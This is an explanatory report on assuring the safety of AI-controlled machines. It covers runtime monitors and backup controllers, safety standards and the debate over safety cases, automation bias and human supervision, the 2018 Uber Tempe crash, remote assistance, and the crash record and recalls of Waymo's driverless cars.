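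4. If the index is below 1 and the network has answered on time, the network's voltage goes to the motor. Otherwise the backup takes over.
5. The backup stays in control until the index falls below 0.1, when the network gets another turn.

The index is *xᵀPx*, where *x* is the list of four numbers and *P* is a matrix of weights. An optimisation program chooses *P* to make the region as large as possible within the set of states the backup can handle. The gap between 0.1 and 1 prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup took over and brought it back.

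The monitor only checks whether the backup could still save the pendulum, which is much easier than working out the best voltage. The calculation takes less than 0.4 microseconds, while sending the numbers to the network and getting an answer can take almost 4,000 microseconds. Conventional methods can verify a monitor this simple. If the monitor were another neural network, engineers would need a safety argument for that network too.

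The argument still has a gap, because a bad enough voltage could push the pendulum from inside the safe region to a point beyond recovery before the monitor's next check. To guarantee safety, the monitor would have to predict the result of each voltage before allowing it. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out because computing time was limited, and report that the problem never occurred in their extensive experiments. Leaving it out is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but a safety case for a distillation column would need a better justification.

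The monitor also has to be independent of the AI. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours, and its monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the misses are unrelated to the causes of the errors, a dangerous error gets through about once every million hours, which is roughly the limit for SIL 2. But if just 1% of the AI's errors have a cause that also disables the monitor, one gets through about once every 91,000 hours, which is too often even for SIL 1.

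According to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in nuclear control systems is software faults shared by identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs. Nesti and colleagues run the network and the monitor in isolated parts of one computer, so that a crash or cyberattack affecting the network shouldn't spread to the monitor. But both use the same angle sensors, so a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

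The pendulum is also unusual because its conventional backup can do the whole job. Conventional software usually can't do the AI's job, so Adelard expects that most handovers will have to go to a person. A fallback that doesn't hand over to a person may need considerable autonomy. Farrell and colleagues describe an inspection drone for underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. It could hit a wall on the way back and, in the worst case, start a fire or an explosion, so the fallback needed its own hazard analysis and tests.

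### What a cautious monitor costs

A monitor that intervenes too readily can make a system safe but not very useful. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier design for driverless cars in which neural networks drive while a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in measurements from a lidar, a laser distance sensor. If the networks miss an obstacle in the car's path, the algorithm stops the car. Under stated conditions, engineers can prove that the algorithm will detect any obstacle that reaches a minimum height, which increases with distance. At *x* metres, the minimum is *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm.

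For example, if *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres, the algorithm is certain to detect a one-metre-tall child from 80 metres away, but a half-metre-tall box from only 30. A car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second can travel at 93 kilometres per hour if it only has to stop for the child, but at only 54 if it also has to stop for the box. Guaranteeing that the car will stop for smaller objects therefore makes it much slower, even if the neural networks could have spotted those objects from farther away.

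The earlier design also has only one way to intervene, a full stop. Bansal and colleagues say this caution can substantially reduce performance even when the neural networks are working correctly. In their design, the monitor first sends the violated limit back to the networks and requests a new plan. It checks the new plan by the same rules and overrides the networks if that plan also fails. This keeps the original guarantee while avoiding some unnecessary stops.

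A more controversial change lets the monitor use the networks' estimate of where the lane is, which safety standards normally prohibit. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds under conditions they derive, such as lane detection not depending on obstacle detection. But in practice, both might use the same camera. If mud on the lens spoiled both results, the monitor might use the wrong lane boundaries and ignore a person in front of the car.

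Faster computers can also reduce the need for caution. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that switching rules worked out in advance are quick to check but become conservative when the proofs behind them are restrictive. The system can instead prove safety as it runs, but it has to finish the proof before the machine needs to act.

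### Hazards nobody defined in advance

Farrell and colleagues report that runtime monitors detected faults deliberately introduced into the space-debris robot. This is useful evidence that the monitors worked, but only for faults that someone had already thought of.

The lidar monitor can deal with some surprises. It would stop for the woman with the umbrella if she was in the car's path, because it only has to detect that something is there. But if a road worker beside an empty lane holds up a handmade stop sign, the neural networks may misread it because their training data contained nothing similar, and the lidar monitor will find no obstacle. Engineers could add a rule for recognising handmade signs, but that is as hard to write as a rule for recognising people.

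Another approach is to detect unfamiliar situations and hand over control. An environment monitor checks whether the inputs are the kind the AI was designed for. For camera images, it generally has to learn what is normal from the training data, so it can fail for the same reasons as the AI. A health monitor checks for signs of uncertainty inside the AI, such as a low confidence score. Adelard warns against interpreting these scores as probabilities, and neural networks can give wrong answers high confidence scores. Adelard also advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs.

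Operators can instead narrow the operational design domain or change the environment. A company could keep its cars away from planned roadworks, though this wouldn't help with an emergency repair that started ten minutes ago. Adelard gives the example of installing extra lights so that a vision system always has enough light. Otherwise, the company has to argue that the possible harm is tolerable or that the cars prevent more harm elsewhere. A monitor greatly strengthens the argument for hazards that engineers can define and measure, but it helps much less with hazards such as a handmade sign.

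### What the main guidance demands

**AMLAS** is a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a machine learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a road sign detector, which might confuse a 30 mph limit with a 60 mph one. The team first defines what the detector does in the car and which hazards it could contribute to. The team then turns the car's safety requirements into requirements for the detector. In the next three stages, the team examines the data, the training and the detector's results on new images, and in the last it examines the detector in the complete car. If the detector misses signs in the rain, for example, the team can go back, tighten the requirements and collect more rainy images.

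AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled data before deployment, rather than language models. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that AMLAS requires a lot of manual work and doesn't fully address models that learn during operation.

**UL 4600** covers whole products that operate without human supervision. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), required a safety case based on claims and gave long lists of prompts for topics to consider. The third edition, which is the latest, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). In *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case, so a company may have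 more to do even after going through every prompt.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is specific to AI in mass-produced road vehicles. It addresses inadequate AI outputs as well as design errors and random hardware faults. Carmakers use it with two older standards, ISO 26262 for faults and ISO 21448 for systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. The process starts with a safety argument and requirements for the AI, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). The requirements should also account for weaknesses that appear in operation, so the team has to revisit them after the car goes on sale. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, but lists two preliminary projects to revise it as abandoned.

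**ISO/IEC TR 5469**, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), applies across industries. It discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. The battery with its temperature trip is an example of the second. The technical report offers guidance rather than requirements. Part 1 of its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set requirements for the same three uses, as DIN's *Artificial intelligence* explains, and engineers will use it alongside existing functional safety standards. Comments on a draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

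| Guidance | What it covers | What it demands | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | One machine learning component | Evidence and an argument from each of six stages | Journal version, 2025 |
| UL 4600 | A whole autonomous product | A safety case that considers a long list of prompts | Third, March 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in production road vehicles | AI safety requirements and an argument that the AI meets them | First, December 2024; revision planned |
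| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Nothing binding | First, January 2024; successor in draft |

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

All this guidance assumes that writing down a safety argument improves safety, and UN rules for automated driving now require safety cases too. The best-known reason to doubt that assumption is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently produced a safety case for the fleet. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had left many hazards unresolved. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had been flying for 30 years. They misjudged the danger of fuel reaching a hot duct, which probably caused the fire.

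Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage this kind of mistake. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which is confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm. Safety cases can also come too late to affect the design. Chen and colleagues note that teams sometimes draw safety case diagrams to document decisions they have already made.

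Assurance 2.0, a method by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, addresses Leveson's objection directly by requiring teams to look for defeaters and try to answer them. In the battery example, someone would get credit for pointing out the possible hot spot. The method still depends on people wanting to find problems in their own work. Chen and colleagues, one of whom works for the self-driving company Wayve, support the approach but say that confirmation bias and handling defeaters in practice are still problems. They propose templates that cover each phase of development under six headings, including people, machines and measurement. Templates can reveal a missing topic, though a hurried team might fill them in without much thought. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

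Independent review should help because outsiders have less reason to want a safety case approved, but independence is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed in that role. A reviewer also needs enough time and technical access to find defeaters, and enough authority to withhold approval.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases work. Leveson found that most publications on safety cases gave opinions or advice on writing them, without testing whether they were effective. In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and used the faulty reasoning they found to help build a taxonomy of fallacies. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway at NASA examined methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and showed that the methods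 could produce implausible results. These studies identify weaknesses, but they don't compare accident rates with and without safety cases. Such a comparison would be difficult because serious accidents are rare, and industries that require safety cases also differ from others in technology, inspections and training.

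## Can a human supervisor catch the AI's mistakes?

Many safety arguments rely on a person to step in when the AI fails. Suppose the AI running a refinery column starts to overheat it. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong and work out whether the cause is the AI, a broken sensor or an unusual batch of crude. They also need time to act, the authority to cut production, and a safe state to bring the column to. If each of these five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the supervisor would prevent only 59% of accidents.

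Adelard recommends that operators raise a concern as soon as something looks odd, even though some investigations will find no fault. It also warns that oversight of highly autonomous systems may shrink to reviewing logs and trends. These reviews can help prevent future accidents but usually happen too late to stop one already under way.

### The ironies of automation

Automation makes several of these conditions harder to meet. Bainbridge (1983) explained why in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving operators with the tasks that were too hard to automate.

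One of those tasks is taking over in an emergency. An experienced operator can move a process to a new temperature smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. But skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the plant like a beginner. The expert also takes over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had learned by running plants by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills.

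Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act without that knowledge.

The other task is monitoring, which Bainbridge called impossible in some cases. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good way to tell which of those decisions are wrong. A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a cooling valve slowly clogs, for example, the controller may keep opening it wider, and the temperature will look normal until the valve can't open any further.

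A 2025 study of doctors supports the concern about skills. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

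### Experiments on vigilance and automation bias

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why British radar operators missed signals. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved one step every second, and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second. Bainbridge cites this work as evidence that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's jumps came about 24 times an hour, but a supervisor may wait months for an AI to make a serious mistake.

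Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flying task. All the students had gauges that were always right, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

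Trained professionals make similar mistakes. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. The researchers put errors into the advice on three cases for half the doctors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. All of them had taken a course on using AI, so the EU AI Act's approach of making supervisors aware of automation bias may not be enough.

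### Why most alarms can be false

If people can't watch for rare faults, an alarm could do it for them. But even an accurate alarm is usually wrong when faults are rare enough. Suppose one sensor reading in 10,000 shows a real fault. A detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings. In a million readings:

- There are 100 real faults, and the detector catches 99 of them.
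- There are 999,900 normal readings, and the detector raises a false alarm on 9,999 of them.

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about one in a hundred, are real. With one reading a minute, the operator would get about 14 false alarms a day and one real one a week. An operator who ignored every alarm would be right 99% of the time, but the plant would hardly produce anything if it were shut down for each alarm.

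Requiring a second detector to agree with the first would help a lot. If the two made unrelated mistakes, about half the remaining alarms would be real, though the pair would miss 2% of faults instead of 1%. But two detectors trained on the same data would probably make many of the same mistakes.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with agencies from six other countries, warns that false alarms from AI distract operators and can lead to further human error. It also warns that operators can rely on the AI so heavily that they miss whatever it misses.

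### How much time a person has

**In a car,** a supervisor may have only a few seconds to act. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take back control from an automated car at 70 miles per hour. Drivers who had been watching the road took 4.6 seconds on average, and those who had been reading took 6.1. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. The drivers had little reason to hurry because there was no emergency, but a car at that speed travels about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds.

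**In a control room,** the time an operator has to step in depends on the process. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown reasonable if the plant could be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge thought they shouldn't build the plant.

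**In a trading system,** nobody can review each decision in time. Matteo Aquilina and colleagues studied races on the London Stock Exchange, in which several firms try to make the same trade at once. The races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a light, at least 25,000 times as long. People can set a program's limits beforehand. They can also switch it off, and exchanges can halt trading, but by then the program may have made thousands of trades.

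### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, whom Uber called an operator, sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

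| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision, but held back braking for a second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
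| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Watched the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its operators to expect them.

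Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash entirely, and by then braking couldn't. Uber was relying on the operator to handle the emergencies that the software couldn't.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

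The investigators also described this kind of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less carefully because it rarely fails. The operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

Uber had also removed several protections that could have made up for an inattentive driver:

- **The second operator.** Until autumn 2017 each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber gave both jobs to one person so that it could run more cars.
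- **The Volvo's own emergency braking.** Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes weren't designed to take commands from both. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the crash in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.
- **Checks on operators.** Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom watched the videos. They had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in the 11 months to February 2018, so they knew it happened. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

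Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber brought back the second operator and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's braking could work alongside Uber's own software, which fixed the technical problem that had justified switching the braking off.

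### Is the human there to take the blame?

In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Lawton and colleagues later warned that doctors could become "liability sinks", legally responsible for AI recommendations that they can't properly check. Critics say more generally that a company can appoint a human supervisor to take responsibility, whether or not that person could have prevented the harm.

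The charge only partly fits Tempe. The operator had working brakes, full authority to use them and probably enough time, and she broke a clear rule against using her phone. But Uber gave her a job that people are known to do badly, removed the colleague who might have noticed, and rarely checked on her. The charge is stronger when a supervisor has no realistic chance to intervene, as when an employee is nominally responsible for thousands of trades a second.

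Supporters of human oversight reply that people can catch errors if their jobs are designed for it. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1993 using a flight simulation in which an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes failed. People who also had to steer and manage fuel missed many of the failures, but people whose only task was to monitor the engines detected them very well. In 1996 Parasuraman and colleagues had busy participants do the engine task themselves for ten minutes. After the automation resumed, those participants caught more of its failures than people who had never taken over. Bainbridge had similarly suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't practical.

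Holding people accountable can improve their supervision. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer errors from over-relying on automation when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability only helps if people know in advance what they are responsible for and have the means to do it.

People are also useful in situations that nobody planned for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that training, procedures and automation would often fail without variation in how people work, though engineers tend to treat that variation as a problem. Bainbridge pointed out that procedures can't cover every event, so operators have to fill in the gaps. This is a good reason to keep skilled people involved, but it doesn't show that they can watch a reliable machine for hours and react within two seconds. The experiments support giving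 supervisors regular practice and few competing tasks, both of which reduce the savings from automation.

### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

Driverless taxis have no operator in the car, but the companies that run them employ remote workers to help when the software has low confidence about what to do, such as at an unusual road closure. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles.

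This ratio doesn't show how much help the cars need. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 340 miles for each hour a remote worker was on duty. If each request took one minute, the staff could in theory have answered one every six miles. Senator Edward J. Markey's office wrote to seven companies and reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven refused to say how often remote workers intervene.

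Most of these workers can't drive the vehicles. Waymo's remote staff give advice, and only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026) explains that remote workers at the trucking company Aurora cannot steer, brake or accelerate. They work 12-hour shifts and respond to requests from the trucks. If nobody answers, the truck is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

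The companies also reported how long data takes to travel between vehicle and worker:

| Company | Delay in one direction, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 on average, 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff in the Philippines |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to the vehicle |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | No figures given |

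The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers Waymo's overseas delay a safety risk and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. There is no equivalent threshold for remote advice. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a car at 45 miles per hour travels about 10 metres while the image and the reply are in transit. It travels much farther while the worker studies the image and decides. Even with no delay, a remote worker would be unlikely to prevent a crash like the one in Tempe.

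The bigger weakness is that remote workers usually get involved only when the software detects that it needs help. Uber's software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising an emergency, and a remote worker waiting for a request would have known nothing about her.

Remote workers can also cause mistakes. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Yet all seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

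## How safe have driverless cars proved in use?

Waymo is the only company that has published enough about its driverless cars for a serious comparison with human drivers. It reports that they drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that, compared with average human drivers over the same distance, they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death.

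Waymo must report its crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. To estimate a human crash rate for comparison, Waymo starts with police crash records and traffic estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. Finally, it raises the human injury rate, because a federal estimate suggests that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police.

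| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate is fairly similar across cities, while the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The differences between cities in the last column therefore come mostly from the benchmark.

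Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals on its graphs, and its totals allow a rough check. They imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected from human drivers. If that benchmark is exactly right, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. The interval for serious injuries is wider, about 85% to 99%, because it is based on only about three crashes, against an expected 58. Chance can't explain differences this large, but a flawed benchmark could exaggerate them.

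Waymo's biggest improvement over the benchmark is at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404. Its cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes, against an expected 93. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark, at 88 rather than 169, and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Checks by other researchers

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and assessed whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. This method avoids guessing how many human crashes go unreported, but it relies on the researchers' judgement.

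Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Some of the smaller categories have too few crashes to be informative. For example, the rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but this is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high.

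Insurance claims offer a different check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, that covered 25.3 million miles. The study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent car models, which have better safety features.

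*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. Abrupt braking by the driverless car could still have caused some of the crashes in which it was hit from behind, though Jang found no sign of this in how the cars were moving at impact.

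This evidence doesn't show how often driverless cars kill people. Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million driverless miles they studied. But human drivers in those areas were involved in a fatal crash only about once every 45 million miles, so they would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none in 50 million miles. Deaths are also hard to attribute. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's method counts crashes like this regardless of who caused them.

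### How much the objections matter

Waymo employees wrote the main analysis, and even the independent studies use Waymo's mileage and crash reports. The wording of those reports matters. Jang used a language model to read operators' crash descriptions. Coded data on the point of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's output agreed for only seven of them. Outside researchers can check Waymo's arithmetic from its published data, but they can't easily tell whether a description leaves something out.

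Waymo raises the reported human injury rate by about 47% to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's overall injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The correction doesn't affect the airbag comparison, which shows a similar reduction.

For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 1.27. Teoh and colleagues covered the whole urban area, without giving extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives most or correcting for unreported crashes. Applying Waymo's correction for unreported crashes raises their rate to 1.87, which would make Waymo's crash rate 64% lower than that of human drivers instead of 90% lower. This probably understates Waymo's safety benefit, because its cars spend more time in crowded districts, but the estimated benefit in San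 Francisco clearly depends on the benchmark.

The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also can't match its cars to human drivers by time of day. Among the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, 48% of Waymo's happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers'. This suggests that Waymo's cars drove on slower streets than the human drivers did, and slower crashes generally hurt fewer people.

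A driverless car travelling between trips often has no occupants to injure. Jang estimated that this explains about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars in how often the more serious crashes injured someone. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in a crash, and that its airbags go off whether or not the car has passengers. The airbag figures make it unlikely that empty cars account for most of the safety benefit.

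Streetsblog USA (2026) objects that the average human driver is far too low a standard for safety, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". The average is still the right comparison for judging the effect of replacing ordinary driving with driverless taxis, but beating it doesn't show that the taxis drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

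Accounting for these objections could considerably shrink Waymo's estimated safety advantage in some places, but it seems unlikely to eliminate it on the city streets where the cars have driven most.

### Why other companies are harder to judge

Teoh and colleagues counted ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, that people would probably or possibly have reported to the police. That total would be much worse than human driving over one million miles but excellent over 100 million. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies don't have to report mileage and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, so nobody outside Zoox can calculate its crash rate.

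Tesla publishes crash figures for privately owned cars whose drivers supervise the software. Those figures measure the software and the driver together, so they can't be used to judge Tesla's driverless taxis. Chinese operators such as Baidu's Apollo Go don't report their crashes in China to NHTSA. To repeat the IIHS calculation in China, researchers would need the driverless mileage, a record of individual crashes, and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

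Waymo's results are also weak evidence about its competitors. Cruise, a General Motors company, also ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, but with its own software and safety practices. It had 41 driverless crashes in the IIHS sample. In October 2023, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise stopped driverless operation that month.

### Closed freeway lanes

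A crash average can also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes with active construction.

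Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to issue a recall. For driverless cars, a recall is usually a software update with a public filing. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covers 3,871 vehicles and says that the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better recognition of cones might not fix the second problem, because the software could detect the closure and still give priority to another hazard.

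The update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote workers more ability to help. It began installing the update on 16 June, resumed freeway driving from 25 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the documents for a second recall list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 10 November, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

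Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. Rivers reports that it covered 4,488 vehicles across two generations of the driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report of 3,871, which is the number in the first recall. By the end of November, Waymo still had no software fix and was keeping its cars off freeways instead.

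The filings describe at least 13 incidents in the spring and 11 in the autumn, so the June update clearly didn't solve the problem. Outsiders can't tell whether it made the incidents rarer, because they don't know how far the cars drove on freeways in each period. None of the autumn incidents caused a collision or an injury. A collision wouldn't have changed the 82% figure anyway, because that figure leaves out freeways.

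### School buses, a power cut and an ambulance

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 Waymo cars began to stop or slow down for these buses and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. An older feature made the cars move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus, so the car drove past the bus.

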